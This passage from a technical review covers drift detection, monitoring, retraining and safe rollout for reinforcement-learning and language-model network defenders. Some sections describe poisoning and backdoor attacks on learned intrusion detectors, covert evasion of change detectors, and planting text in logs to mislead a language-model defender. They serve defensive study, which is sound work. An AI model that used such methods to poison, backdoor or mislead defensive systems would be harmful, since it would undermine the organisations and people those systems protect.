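This evidence comes from an agent that was still learning and received a reward at every step. A defender with a fixed policy couldn't have found new routes, so its reward might well have stayed low. Without a reward, it also couldn't calculate its prediction error. An engineer could instead have it forecast something observable, such as the next set of alerts, but this would detect only changes that affect what the agent does. If decoys stop working on a server where the agent never places any, its forecasts remain accurate.

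### CUSUM and ADWIN

A single surprising step proves little, so a monitor has to combine evidence over time. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, keeps a running total of the evidence for a change. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give it as

$$W_n = \max\left\{0,\ W_{n-1} + \ln\frac{f_1(x_n)}{f_0(x_n)}\right\}, \qquad W_0 = 0$$

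where $f_0(x_n)$ is the probability of observation $x_n$ before the change and $f_1(x_n)$ its probability afterwards. The monitor raises an alarm when $W_n$ reaches a threshold $b$.

Suppose an alert normally appears in 1 percent of steps, and a change in the network raises this to 5.5 percent. Each alert adds ln(5.5) = 1.70 to the total, and each step without one subtracts about 0.047. Before the change, the total falls by an average of 0.03 per step and keeps returning to zero, since about 37 quiet steps cancel one alert. After the change, it rises by an average of 0.05 per step. With a threshold of 11.5, it takes at least seven alerts fairly close together to trigger the alarm.

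The average rise after the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D(f_1\|f_0)$, in nats. It measures how much evidence one observation provides that the change has happened.

CUSUM requires the distributions before and after the change, $f_0$ and $f_1$, to be specified in advance, but an engineer rarely knows what the next change will look like. A simpler version adds up how far each observation exceeds its training average, less a small allowance for noise. Another method compares a window of recent data with older data. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) notes that a fixed-length window can miss rapid changes if it is long and gradual changes if it is short.

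ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published in 2007, adjusts the length of its window automatically. It adds each new value to the window, then checks whether any point splits the window into an older and a newer part with clearly different averages. If one does, ADWIN signals drift and discards the older part. A setting between 0 and 1 controls how large the difference must be. Suppose a defender's forecast error averages 0.1 over 4,000 steps and then 0.3 over the next 1,000. ADWIN would drop the first 4,000 values and grow its window again from the remaining 1,000.

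ADWIN works with any measurement that stays within known limits, and *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) describes it as one of the few drift detectors with guarantees on both false alarms and missed changes. However, it compares live data only with earlier live data, so it would not detect a mismatch between the company's network and the simulator that had been there since the first day. A CUSUM that takes its pre-change distribution $f_0$ from the training data could detect that mismatch.

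### How long detection takes

A lower threshold brings faster alarms and more false ones. If a monitor may raise one false alarm every $N$ steps on average, the average delay before it detects a real change is about

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln N}{D(f_1\|f_0)}$$

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the formula as the evidence needed divided by the evidence gained per step. For large $N$, no detector can do better than this in the worst case, and CUSUM achieves it.

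With one false alarm per 100,000 steps and a divergence of 0.05 nats, the detection delay is ln(100,000)/0.05, or about 230 steps. If the monitor polls the network every 30 seconds, the delay is nearly two hours, about as long as an unopposed attack took in the Swedish cyber range. The table gives the delay for other values at the same polling rate.

| Divergence per step | One false alarm per 1,000 steps (8 hours) | Per 100,000 steps (35 days) | Per 10 million steps (9.5 years) |
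|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 nats | 7 minutes | 12 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 0.05 nats | 1.2 hours | 1.9 hours | 2.7 hours |
| 0.005 nats | 12 hours | 19 hours | 27 hours |

Making false alarms 100 times rarer adds less than an hour to the detection delay in the middle row. A change that produces a tenth as much evidence takes ten times as long to detect, so better sensors help much more than a better threshold.

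Large networks need a stricter threshold for each machine. If each of 1,000 machines has its own test, one false alarm per 100,000 steps (35 days) on each machine adds up to one every 50 minutes across the company. Reducing the company-wide rate to one every 35 days requires a limit of one per 100 million steps on each machine, which raises the detection delay from 1.9 to 3.1 hours.

These figures are based on the assumption that observations are independent. Network alerts often come in bursts, because one faulty program can set off the same alert for an hour. A CUSUM that counts every alert in a burst as independent evidence will raise more false alarms than the formula predicts, and raising the threshold to compensate lengthens the detection delay.

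### A monitor for a CAGE 2 defender

Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*, built a monitor for the behaviour-tree defender that can switch policies mid-episode. The monitor flags a step when the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ under action $a$ is at most a threshold $\rho$ in the training data.

The defender ran against each of two attackers, B-line and Meander, for 10,000 episodes of 100 steps to collect training data. This took about 27 hours per attacker and produced a million transitions for each. A separate probabilistic neural network stores the transitions for each attacker. Its middle layer has one unit for every recorded transition, and its output layer has one unit for every distinct state that occurred. Given a state and an action, the network activates the states that followed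 them in training and calculates their probabilities from the number of matches. In effect, the network is a large table of counts, and building it took about four minutes.

They then tested several thresholds against the same attackers, when nothing had changed.

| Threshold $\rho$ | Meander episodes with a flagged step | B-line episodes with a flagged step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 of 1,000 | 1 of 1,000 |
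| 0.00001 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 782 of 1,000 |
| 0.0001 or more | 1,000 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |

Even the smallest positive threshold made the monitor useless against Meander, whose random choices produce rare transitions in every episode. Samaddar and colleagues therefore set the threshold $\rho$ to zero, so that the monitor no longer uses the probabilities and flags any transition that never occurred in training. It still raised at least 15 false alarms in 100,000 steps against Meander.

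The main tests used an attacker that changed tactics during an episode. In one test, the attacker switched from Meander to B-line, and the defender had a policy and a table for each tactic. The monitor flagged the switch at the next step. The defender then restored the affected machine and changed to its B-line policy one step later. Episodes with this restore contained zero to two flagged transitions. When the defender changed policy without restoring the machine, it kept moving through unfamiliar states, because neither policy had been trained from the situation left by the switch.

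The other test removed the B-line policy, its table and the part of the tree that selects policies, which made B-line an unknown attacker. The monitor again reacted promptly, but it flagged far more transitions per episode because the defender had no suitable policy to switch to.

These results depend on CAGE 2 producing only a small subset of its possible states, so a million examples cover most of the states that occur. A real network has many more combinations. If each host had just one alert that could be on or off, 13 hosts could produce 8,192 patterns and 40 hosts about a trillion. Ordinary users would set off alerts independently, so new combinations would keep appearing, and a monitor with $\rho = 0$ would flag each one. Adding a fourteenth host would make every observation new. Samaddar and colleagues tested only in the simulator and note that transitions may differ on a real testbed.

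### Newer monitors for reinforcement-learning agents

Monitors from 2025 and 2026 mostly replace the table of past transitions with a score for how unusual a step is, which also works for situations that resemble the training data without matching it exactly. Researchers often evaluate these scores by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen changed step scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Perfect separation gives an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

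Prashant and colleagues trained five neural networks to reconstruct each new state, given the one before it. A large reconstruction error suggests an unfamiliar transition. They set the error threshold by conformal prediction, which ranks each new error among errors from a set of calibration examples. The monitor raises an alarm only if the errors from all five networks exceed the threshold. On four simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, the overall AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.88.

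Prashant and colleagues also say their conformal prediction method guarantees a chosen detection rate. But the calibration examples all come from the training environment, so they show only how errors are distributed when nothing has changed. The guarantee holds if changed transitions produce errors at least as large as familiar ones, and a quiet intrusion may not. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate also brings a high false-alarm rate. Conformal prediction can reliably control the false-alarm rate as long as the network stays the same, but even a 1 percent rate would mean about 29 false alarms a day at 30-second polling.

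Simple monitors can work well. An earlier detector, DEXTER, calculated 794 features for every measurement it followed. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) uses two: the average over a recent window, and how similar the latest value is to the others in that window. It needed about 600 times less computation and was about 5 percentage points more accurate on average than strong alternatives. But it scores each measurement separately and averages the results, so a change in just one of CAGE 2's 52 bits would have little effect on the overall score.

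A detector with a good AUROC can still raise an alarm too late. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on nine kinds of change in a lunar-landing task. Each change began at step 166 of 500, and a detector that never raised an alarm got the maximum delay of 334 steps. The table covers four of the detectors.

| Detector | AUROC | Average delay in steps | Ordinary steps flagged when it catches 95% of changed ones |
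|---|---|---|---|
| Learned model of transitions | 0.874 | 272 | 38% |
| Features of recent windows | 0.839 | 49 | 38% |
| Distance from the training average | 0.649 | 109 | 74% |
| CUSUM | 0.495 | 146 | 81% |

The detector with the best AUROC was the slowest of the eight to raise an alarm. Its threshold was the highest score in the ordinary validation data, and few changed steps scored above it until late in the episode. A lower threshold would have brought earlier alarms, but catching 95 percent of changed steps would also have meant flagging 38 percent of ordinary ones. On a network polled every 30 seconds, that would be about 1,090 wrongly flagged steps a day.

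CUSUM's poor result is consistent with the theory. The benchmark used the simpler version, which adds up deviations from an average, and that version's score tended to rise late in episodes where nothing had changed.

The kind of change mattered as much as the detector. Several detectors recognised noisy or missing sensor readings almost perfectly. The hardest change to detect affected the spacecraft's movement only when the agent fired its main engine, and the best detector's AUROC was only 0.636. A network command that has stopped working is a similar problem, because the fault can't be observed until the agent uses the command. Late observations were also hard to detect, with a best AUROC of 0.697, and late alerts were among the faults in the Swedish cyber range.

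The lander's observations are eight numbers that mostly change smoothly, whereas a network defender's are sparse alerts and 0-or-1 flags. The benchmark is therefore better evidence about the trade-offs between detectors than about which one a company should install.

### Telling an attack from a software rollout

An OOD alarm cannot by itself distinguish an attack from a harmless change, because both can make the data unfamiliar. When a company installs new software, unfamiliar processes start on many machines, new connections appear and some computers restart. An intruder moving through the network can cause the same changes. A familiar attack may not trigger an alarm at all. With the table built from B-line attacks, the CAGE 2 monitor flagged only 1 of 1,000 episodes in which B-line was attacking.

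Because network changes are much more common than serious attacks, most alarms will be about changes. Suppose a company makes 200 noticeable changes a year and suffers four intrusions, and its monitor detects 90 percent of both but also raises one false alarm every 35 days. It will raise about 194 alarms a year, of which 180 are for changes, about 10 are false and between three and four are for intrusions. Only about 2 percent of the alarms are therefore for intrusions.

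Change records can improve these odds. Many companies log planned work, including which machines it affects and when. If the log explains 95 percent of the alarms caused by changes, staff have about 23 alarms a year left to investigate. Nine come from changes the log doesn't explain, ten are false alarms, and the rest, about 16 percent of the 23, are real intrusions.

This calculation assumes that no intrusion coincides with planned work. If the company ignored every alarm during a rollout, it would miss an intruder active at that time. The company should therefore use a record of planned work to explain only the effects it expects from that work. An update to the web servers can explain new processes on those servers but not a new connection from payroll to an outside address. Records can also be incomplete or false. An inventory refreshed weekly may not include a machine added this morning,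 and an intruder with an administrator's account might be able to edit the log.

The pattern of a change can also help identify its cause. A rollout usually reaches similar machines on a schedule, while an intruder has to move along available connections. Silencing an alert rule removes that alert everywhere at once. These patterns are not decisive, since an intruder who controls the company's update system can produce the same pattern as a rollout.

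### Slow attacks and harmless drift

An attacker can also change its behaviour gradually. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) proves that an attacker who knows CUSUM's false-alarm limit can stay close enough to normal behaviour to make the detection delay grow in proportion to the time between false alarms, rather than to the logarithm of that time. With one false alarm every 35 days, detection could take weeks instead of two hours. The attacker must do less at each step to achieve this, so the total damage may still be limited.

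Adaptive windows have a related weakness. If suspicious traffic increases slowly enough, ADWIN's window fills with it and the new level becomes the baseline. If the defender also retrains on this traffic, the attacker can influence what it learns. A second monitor that always compares the network with a fixed, trusted period would catch the gradual rise, but it would also keep raising alarms about legitimate changes until somebody updated the reference period.

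Many legitimate changes don't harm the policy. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network to balance a pole on a moving cart, then varied gravity and the pole's length and mass. In many settings, the movements became very unlikely given the training data, yet the pole stayed up. On average, the controller coped well with changes in mass but did worse under stronger gravity. A monitor that flagged every unfamiliar movement would have raised many needless alarms.

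Lin and colleagues therefore predict whether the system is about to break a safety rule, whether or not its inputs are familiar. For a network defender, such a rule might be that every critical service stays available for the next 20 steps. To account for errors in the predictions, they use adaptive conformal prediction, which gives a range of likely outcomes and adjusts it after each step:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \eta(\alpha - e_t)$$

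Here $\alpha$ is the share of outcomes that may fall outside the range, $\alpha_t$ is the working value at step $t$, and $\eta$ is the size of the adjustments. If the outcome falls outside the range, $e_t$ is 1 and the next range gets wider. Otherwise $e_t$ is 0 and the next range gets slightly narrower.

Over a long period, the share of misses approaches $\alpha$ however the environment changes. With a target of 5 percent and $\eta = 0.01$, the share is certain to be within one percentage point of the target after 10,000 steps, or about three and a half days at 30-second polling. This is only an average, so most of the misses could still occur during one attack. The method also needs the true outcome soon after each prediction, which is available for service outages but not for compromises that nobody discovers.

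### What to do after an alarm

The CAGE 2 monitor responds to every alarm by restoring the affected machine. This made sense in its tests, where the alarms that mattered came from an attacker changing tactics. On a company network, if a software rollout set off the alarm, restoring the machine would undo the rollout and interrupt users. Samaddar and colleagues say their goal is to hand unfamiliar situations to human experts, but their experiments didn't include any experts.

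The right response to an alarm depends on how likely it is to be an attack. Under the Swedish scoring, blocking an office computer was worthwhile only above a 36 percent chance of compromise. An unexplained alarm with a 16 percent chance of being an intrusion is below that threshold, so a person should look at it before anyone loses access. For a machine rated 5, the top score, for confidentiality and integrity but only 1 for availability, the same formula gives a threshold of 5 percent, so the same alarm would make an immediate block reasonable.

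Handing over control works only if an analyst is available. If detection takes two hours and the analyst needs another 30 minutes to respond, a fast attacker may already have finished. Until the analyst responds, the agent could keep observing and place decoys, but ask for approval before restoring a machine or shutting it down. A temporary block that expires automatically would do less damage if the alarm was false. These limits would slow the defence during a real attack, so a company would have to choose them separately for its most valuable machines.

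A rule-based fallback is faster than a person, but it needs as much testing as the learned policy. With ordinary users present in the Swedish cyber range, the hand-written rule lost more than three times as many points to the guided attacker as doing nothing did, so switching to that rule after every OOD alarm would have made matters worse. A fallback can also fail for the same reason as the policy it replaces. If someone silences an alert rule, a script that waits for that alert will never run, so the fallback needs a separate source of information, such as network traffic or the machines' own logs.

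## Updating an agent that is already defending a network

After a drift alarm, an engineer can restrict an outdated policy or hand its work to an analyst, but the company still needs a new policy. Suppose that every 30 days the network changes in a way that matters, and that detecting the change, retraining the policy and testing it take 3 days in total. The policy is then out of date 10 percent of the time. The table gives this share for other cases.

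| Time between changes | Update takes 4 hours | Update takes 3 days | Update takes 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 2.4% | 43% | Always out of date |
| 30 days | 0.6% | 10% | 33% |
| 90 days | 0.2% | 3.3% | 11% |

If changes come at random, once every 30 days on average, and each update takes three days, the policy is out of date for $1 - e^{-3/30}$, or 9.5 percent, of the time. This is slightly less than 3/30, or 10 percent, because two changes sometimes fall within the same three days.

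Intrusions may cluster on the days when the agent's policy is out of date, because news of a software flaw prompts both attacks and patches that change the network. If a company's four intrusions a year came at random times, it would expect 0.4 of them to fall on those days, but clustering would raise that number. Planned changes are easier to handle. If the IT department announces a server move a week ahead, an engineer can retrain and test the policy before the move, so the move may not leave it out of date at all.

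Testing an updated policy may take longer than retraining it. Le and Stadler's defender trained in about an hour. Testing a policy for 30 two-hour episodes, about as many as each automated defender had in the Swedish cyber range, would take 60 hours on one copy of the network or 12 hours on five copies in parallel.

### Retraining in a digital twin

A digital twin is an emulated copy of a network that engineers keep in step with the original. Hammar and Stadler (2022), in *An Online Framework for Adapting Security Policies in Dynamic IT Environments*, used one to automate the whole update. Their twin runs copies of the company's main software in containers, and the framework updates it when the real network changes. The update then has four steps:

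1. The twin runs staged attacks and records the alerts, the defender's actions and the rewards.
2. The framework uses the latest 50 recordings to re-estimate the observation function.
3. A reinforcement-learning program retrains the policy in a simulator built from that estimate.
4. The new policy defends the twin against more staged attacks, and the framework installs it on the real network only if it proves effective.

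The defender receives a weighted count of alerts every 30 seconds. It takes a defensive action, such as dropping suspicious traffic, when the estimated probability of an intrusion passes a learned threshold, as in Hammar and Stadler's intrusion-timing game. Retraining therefore only has to adjust a few thresholds.

In the experiment, the number of clients using the network rose and fell over 50 hours, and the number of alerts changed with it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the defender puts the chance of an intrusion at 5 percent and then receives an unusually high alert count. At night, such a count occurs in 1 percent of ordinary time steps and 20 percent of steps during an intrusion, so the estimate rises to 51 percent. At the busiest hour, it occurs in 15 percent of ordinary steps and 30 percent of steps during an intrusion, so the estimate rises only to about 10 percent. A defender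 that still used the night-time model at the busiest hour would block ordinary clients.

Hammar and Stadler updated the model and the policy every 10 minutes. The average reward stayed close to that of an ideal defender that knew exactly when each intrusion began. Their earlier method, which didn't update its policy, did worse as the load changed. However, only the number of clients varied, while the machines, their weaknesses and the attacker's strategy stayed the same. The rewards also came from the digital twin, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the twin differed from the network it copies.

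Collecting enough data can take longer than retraining. *The Cyber Security Learning Environment (CSLE)* (2026), which documents a platform for building digital twins, describes alert distributions estimated from 21,000 to 23,000 measurements taken 30 seconds apart. Collecting that many would take seven or eight days with one twin, more than twice as long as the whole update in the opening example, or about a day and a half with five twins in parallel. One of the platform's simulation models also assumes that clients' behaviour never changes, so drift in ordinary traffic would make that model wrong.

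### Planning with several possible models

A defender can also start adapting before anyone has built an accurate new model. *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes conjectural online learning, in which the defender keeps a set of possible models, which need not include the true one, and a probability for each. The paper's example of a wrong model comes from 2017, when many organisations first treated the NotPetya malware, which spread worldwide, as ordinary ransomware, although its purpose was destruction.

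After each observation $o_t$, the defender updates the probability $\rho_t$ of each model $\theta$ by Bayes' rule:

$$\rho_t(\theta) \propto \Pr(o_t \mid \theta, b_{t-1})\,\rho_{t-1}(\theta)$$

Here $b_{t-1}$ is the defender's previous estimate of how many servers are compromised. The defender then draws one model at random according to these probabilities and uses rollout to plan as if that model were true. For each available action, it calculates the expected cost over a few steps, assuming it follows a simple base policy afterwards, and chooses the action with the lowest expected cost. It replans at every step, so it needs no separate retraining.

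If the chosen model is correct, rollout does at least as well as the base policy. Its shortfall from the best policy is at most $2\gamma^\ell/(1-\gamma)$ times the base policy's shortfall, where $\ell$ is the number of steps it looks ahead and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this multiplier falls below 1 only when $\ell$ reaches 528, and the computation grows exponentially with $\ell$. Rollout may still work well with a short lookahead, but this bound doesn't guarantee it.

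The researchers used a digital twin of 64 servers to compare the method with fixed rules in Snort, a widely used intrusion-detection system. At step 50, they changed how often clients and the attacker set off alerts.

| Alert | Clients, before | Attacker, before | Clients, after | Attacker, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| Medium priority | 10% | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| High priority | 5% | 30% | 30% | 80% |

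Before the change, attack traffic was three times as likely as client traffic to set off a medium-priority alert. Afterwards it was only a third as likely, so a rule that blocked all traffic that set off these alerts now did more harm than good. Conjectural online learning and a rule based on high-priority alerts blocked the least client traffic. Conjectural online learning also blocked the most attack traffic, along with the medium-priority rule. This is a good result, but the defender's set of candidate models contained only the one that was true before the change and the one that was true afterwards.

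Evidence gathered before a change can also slow the defender's response to it. With the client figures in the table, 50 observations of client traffic before the change would typically make the old model nearly 4 billion times as likely as the new one. The defender would then need about 39 observations after the change to consider the two models equally likely. Discounting older evidence would shorten this delay.

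The method converged in about 13 minutes with two possible models and 30 minutes with 192. It took more than three hours when the defender was also unsure which of four planning horizons the attacker used. PPO took about 9 minutes against a fixed attacker, while fictitious play, which looks for an equilibrium, took about 80 hours. Hammar, Li and colleagues caution that these methods solve different problems. Their proof that the model probabilities converge assumes that the network stops changing, and the probabilities did not converge when the number of clients changed at every step.

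### Training on running machines

FOE-Dreamer (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) trains a defender without a separate simulator. Du and Kiekintveld tested it on eight virtual machines with real software, emulated users and staged attacks. They call this an "operational network", but it was not a production network.

In each training cycle, the current policy first defends eight copies of the network for one episode each, which takes about eight minutes. FOE-Dreamer uses recordings of these episodes to train a world model, a set of neural networks that predict the next observations and rewards. The policy then practises on these predictions, without using the virtual machines or interrupting users.

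The world model has separate parts for the effects of the defender's actions, ordinary user activity, and the attacker's behaviour. If an administrator logs in just as the defender isolates a host, and alerts increase, a model without this separation could easily attribute the increase to the isolation. In a check of the finished model, the part meant for user activity explained 72 to 79 percent of the variation in that activity, while the part for the defender's actions explained only 14 to 18 percent.

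The cautious attacker in the tests left a machine at the first sign of a decoy, while the opportunistic one carried on if the target was valuable. The table gives the average points lost per episode after three days of training. Rainbow and IQN are reinforcement-learning methods that do not use a world model.

| Defender | Cautious attacker | Opportunistic attacker |
|---|---|---|
| FOE-Dreamer | 48 | 38 |
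| World model without the separate parts or attacker model | 78 | 58 |
| Rainbow | 102 | 76 |
| IQN | 118 | 84 |
| Hand-written rules | 138 | 88 |
| Random actions | 152 | 242 |
| Do nothing | 178 | 285 |

FOE-Dreamer lost about half as many points as Rainbow. Nearly half of that improvement came from the plain world model, and the rest came from the separate parts and the attacker model.

Three days of training allow at most about 3,900 episodes across the eight copies, since restoring the machines after each one takes at least 35 seconds. That is far fewer than the 25,000 episodes that Bates and colleagues used in CAGE 2. But every episode contained an attack, and a company with four intrusions a year would need nearly a thousand years to experience 3,900 of them. Training also used a record of the attacker's true actions, which exists only for staged attacks. A company would therefore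 still have to train the defender on a copy of its network.

Du and Kiekintveld used the same two scripted attackers and the same layout in training and testing. Their results show that a defender can learn on running software in a few days, but not that it can keep up as the network changes. In the opening example, three days of training would take all the time allowed for an update. Starting from the old policy might be quicker, but Du and Kiekintveld did not test this.

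### Language models that need no retraining

A large language model can read a description of the current network, so a company might only have to update that description when the network changes. *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah, 2026) tested this idea in Cyberwheel on networks of 15, 100 and 1,010 hosts. A planner chose a subnet every five steps, and an executor placed a decoy there, isolated a host or did nothing. The language models received no training for the task, while the PPO defender trained separately on each network. The table gives the share of steps in which the attacker disrupted its target.

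| Planner and executor | 15 hosts | 100 hosts | 1,010 hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO for both | 1.2% | 5.1% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B as planner, PPO as executor | 16.5% | 3.2% | 9.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B for both | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B for both | 0.6% | 0.25% | 0.1% |
| Trendyol-70B, specialised in security, for both | 0.05% | 2.8% | 11.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B for both | 4.5% | 5.8% | 14.1% |

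The best language model almost completely prevented disruption at every network size, but smaller and more specialised models were less reliable. A language model that only chose the subnet helped much less. On the largest network, three different planners gave identical results when paired with the PPO executor, which suggests that their choices did not affect its actions.

The three published measures cover the attacker's progress and failures but not needless isolation of healthy hosts. The reward penalised such isolation, but the results don't include the total reward, so a defender could have scored well on these measures by cutting off many users. The Swedish tests showed how damaging that can be. The comparison used one random seed, 20 episodes per setting and a scripted attacker. It didn't include graph policies, which handle larger networks better than ordinary PPO. Doppalapudi and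 colleagues leave unfamiliar layouts and attackers to future work.

A smaller language model can also match PPO after general training on security incidents. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2025) describes a 14-billion-parameter model trained on 68,000 examples of incidents and responses. For each decision, the system looks up current threat information and generates three possible actions. The model then predicts their outcomes, and the system chooses the action with the shortest expected recovery time.

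The language model's recovery times were similar to PPO's on CAGE 2, with decoys excluded, and on a second simulated intrusion. PPO needed 10 to 20 minutes of training for each incident, which the researchers consider impractical, but this would add little to a three-day update. Building an accurate simulator for each incident, which the language model doesn't need, would be a greater obstacle than the training time.

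On logs from real and staged attacks, 8.4 percent of the model's actions were ineffective and 3 percent of recoveries failed, so Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu recommend that people check most actions before they take effect. The average recovery score, where lower is better, worsened only slightly, from 13.5 to 14.7, when the model did not look up current threat information, but rose to 20.9 when it did not compare several actions. However, the attack logs came from datasets dated 2014 to 2024, so they were a poor test of how the system handles new threats.

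In *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025) put language models and reinforcement-learning agents in the same CAGE 4 teams and found strengths and weaknesses in both. The clearest test on a changed network is still the one with unseen addresses, in which a language model outperformed every other attack-simulation agent. Ondřej and colleagues recommend language models when nothing is known about a network beforehand, and their role-based agent when the network's layout is known.

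A language model still depends on an accurate description of the network. If the inventory lists payroll on its old server, the model may protect the wrong machine, just as an outdated policy would. An intruder could also mislead the model by planting text, such as a false username, in log entries that it reads.

### Forgetting old attacks and struggling to learn new ones

Training a neural network on new data changes the same weights that store what it learned before. If the new data cover only the latest attack, the network may lose its response to older ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The usual remedy is replay, which mixes stored examples from earlier training into each update.

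*Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (Ariffin, Haris and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects in an intrusion detector that classifies traffic but takes no defensive actions. The researchers divided a public dataset into four stages with new types of attack. A detector trained on the stages in sequence ended with 0.5 percent accuracy, while one with replay reached 99.9 percent. A method that discourages changes to important weights reached only 3 percent. Ordinary traffic appeared in only one stage. Adding some to every stage reduced forgetting, so a detector that keeps training on a live network's ordinary traffic may forget less.

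When Potteiger and colleagues retrained KEEP, mixing old attackers with the new one also largely protected it from forgetting. But the right training settings may differ between defenders. Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues trained PPO and two other algorithms on four parking tasks in succession and found the algorithms overly sensitive to training settings (*Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

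Replay causes a problem in a changing network because the policy should forget some of what it learned. After the payroll server moves from slot 3 to slot 8, training on old recordings would keep reinforcing the policy's habit of restoring slot 3. An engineer could avoid this by storing the attacks instead of the recordings and running them again in a twin of the current network. The policy would then practise against old attackers without relearning the old layout.

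Preserving old knowledge too strongly can cause the opposite problem, loss of plasticity, in which a neural network becomes less able to learn anything new. An attacker may be able to cause this. *Catastrophic Learning* (Kluss and Bunzel, 2026) reports more than 4,480 simulations in which altered training data made it harder for image classifiers to learn the current task or a later one. The later task's own data could be clean, which makes the cause hard to find.

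These results come from small image datasets, not network defenders. A sensible precaution would be to train a new policy from scratch occasionally and compare it with the repeatedly updated one. If the new policy learns the latest attacks much better, the updated one has probably lost plasticity. Training the new policy would take only minutes for some defenders but another three days for FOE-Dreamer.

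### Exploration and limits on actions

A learning agent has to try actions whose effects it doesn't know. FOE-Dreamer's testbed had five kinds of action, including isolating a machine and rebooting it. An agent choosing among these at random would isolate or reboot a machine about 40 times in an eight-minute episode. Random actions still lost fewer points than doing nothing, but only because every episode contained an attack.

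Exploring in a digital twin avoids most of this disruption, and limits on the live agent's actions can contain the rest. If the Swedish defender had been allowed to shut down or block at most two machines at a time, it could have lost no more than 2,400 points per episode to its own actions, even if both machines had the highest availability rating. One graph policy lost 11,770. Nobody has tested this limit in the cyber range, and it would prevent the agent from isolating a third machine during a serious attack.

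FOE-Dreamer's failures show both sides of this trade-off. Before it had identified which attacker it faced, it sometimes alternated between isolating and rebooting machines, which disrupted users for no benefit. A minimum wait between such actions would have limited the disruption. But it also sometimes used both of its decoys within the first 30 steps and had none left when the attacker moved to another machine. A defender with a limited number of actions therefore has to learn when to save them, and an attacker might try to make it waste them.

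### Poisoned training data

An intruder who can influence the data used for an update may be able to train the defender to treat the intrusion as normal. Suppose alerts appear in 1 percent of steps in normal operation and in 5.5 percent during an intrusion. If an intruder is active during 20 percent of the period that the company records as normal, the estimated normal rate rises to 1.9 percent. The updated model then estimates that an alert is 2.9 times as likely during an intrusion as in normal operation, down from 5.5 times. A CUSUM monitor that used the new estimate would take more than twice as long to detect the intrusion at the same false-alarm rate.

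Replay gives attackers another opportunity, because altered examples remain in storage and affect every later update. Ariffin and colleagues changed the labels of stored examples in their intrusion detector. When they changed 1 percent of the labels, the smallest share they tested, accuracy fell from above 99.9 percent to 0.5 percent, a drop that would be easy to notice.

They also tested a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes the detector accept an attack. The pattern was in the timing between packets, which an attacker can control. Overall accuracy stayed above 97 percent, but 95 to 100 percent of attacks with the pattern succeeded. An engineer who checked only overall accuracy would probably have approved the update.

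These experiments used a classifier, so they don't show how much poisoned data a reinforcement-learning defender could tolerate. Staged attacks in a digital twin offer some protection because the engineer knows when each attack begins and so doesn't have to guess which data are normal. This protection is weaker if the twin's ordinary traffic is copied from the live network. A company can also keep a trusted set of older recordings that the live system cannot change, and test every update on it. These tests would reveal a general loss of accuracy but not a backdoor whose pattern is missing from the recordings.

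### Shadow running, staged release and rollback

In shadow running, the new policy receives live observations and records the actions it would take, while the old policy stays in control. This is a safe way to find needless responses, but it takes time. If the new policy would have isolated no healthy machines in $n$ days, an engineer can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below about $3/n$ per day. Three days without a mistake are enough to rule out a rate above one a day, but ruling out a rate above one every 30 days takes 90 days, and the network in the opening example would change three more times in that period.

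Shadow running is also a poor test of how well a policy stops attacks. With four intrusions a year, a three-day trial has only about a 3 percent chance of including one. The policy's actions are recorded but never take effect, so their consequences can't be observed. Staging attacks in a twin addresses both problems, and Hammar and Stadler required each new policy to pass such a test before it was installed. They don't report how many policies failed or whether any bad ones passed, so their results are only indirect evidence that the test works.

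In a staged release, the new policy takes control of a few machines before the rest. Suppose it wrongly isolates 2 percent of healthy machines each day in a company with 1,000 machines. A full release would cut off about 20 machines on the first day. A trial on 100 machines would cut off about two and still have an 87 percent chance of revealing the problem within a day.

Testing an update on some machines first leaves the others with an outdated policy for longer. If the trial lasts two days, 900 machines wait five days for an up-to-date policy instead of three, and the average machine is out of date 16 percent of the time instead of 10. Running different policies across the network may also produce inconsistent responses to an intruder who moves between the areas they defend, so a trial on a whole subnet would be safer than one on scattered machines.

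If the new policy fails, the company can return to the old one almost immediately. However, the network has changed since the old policy was trained, so that policy may need tighter limits than before. Returning to it also doesn't undo the actions the new policy took. FOE-Dreamer's testbed could restore all eight machines from saved copies in 35 to 90 seconds, but in a company this would delete any work staff had saved on the machines since the copies were made. Reconnecting isolated machines is less destructive, though the Swedish defender had no command for it.

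Rolling back after poisoning is harder because the previous policy may have learned from the same poisoned data. If an intruder had influenced the data for three months and the company updated its policy every month, the last three policies would be suspect. The company would need an older policy and its training data, stored where neither the intruder nor the defending agent could alter them.
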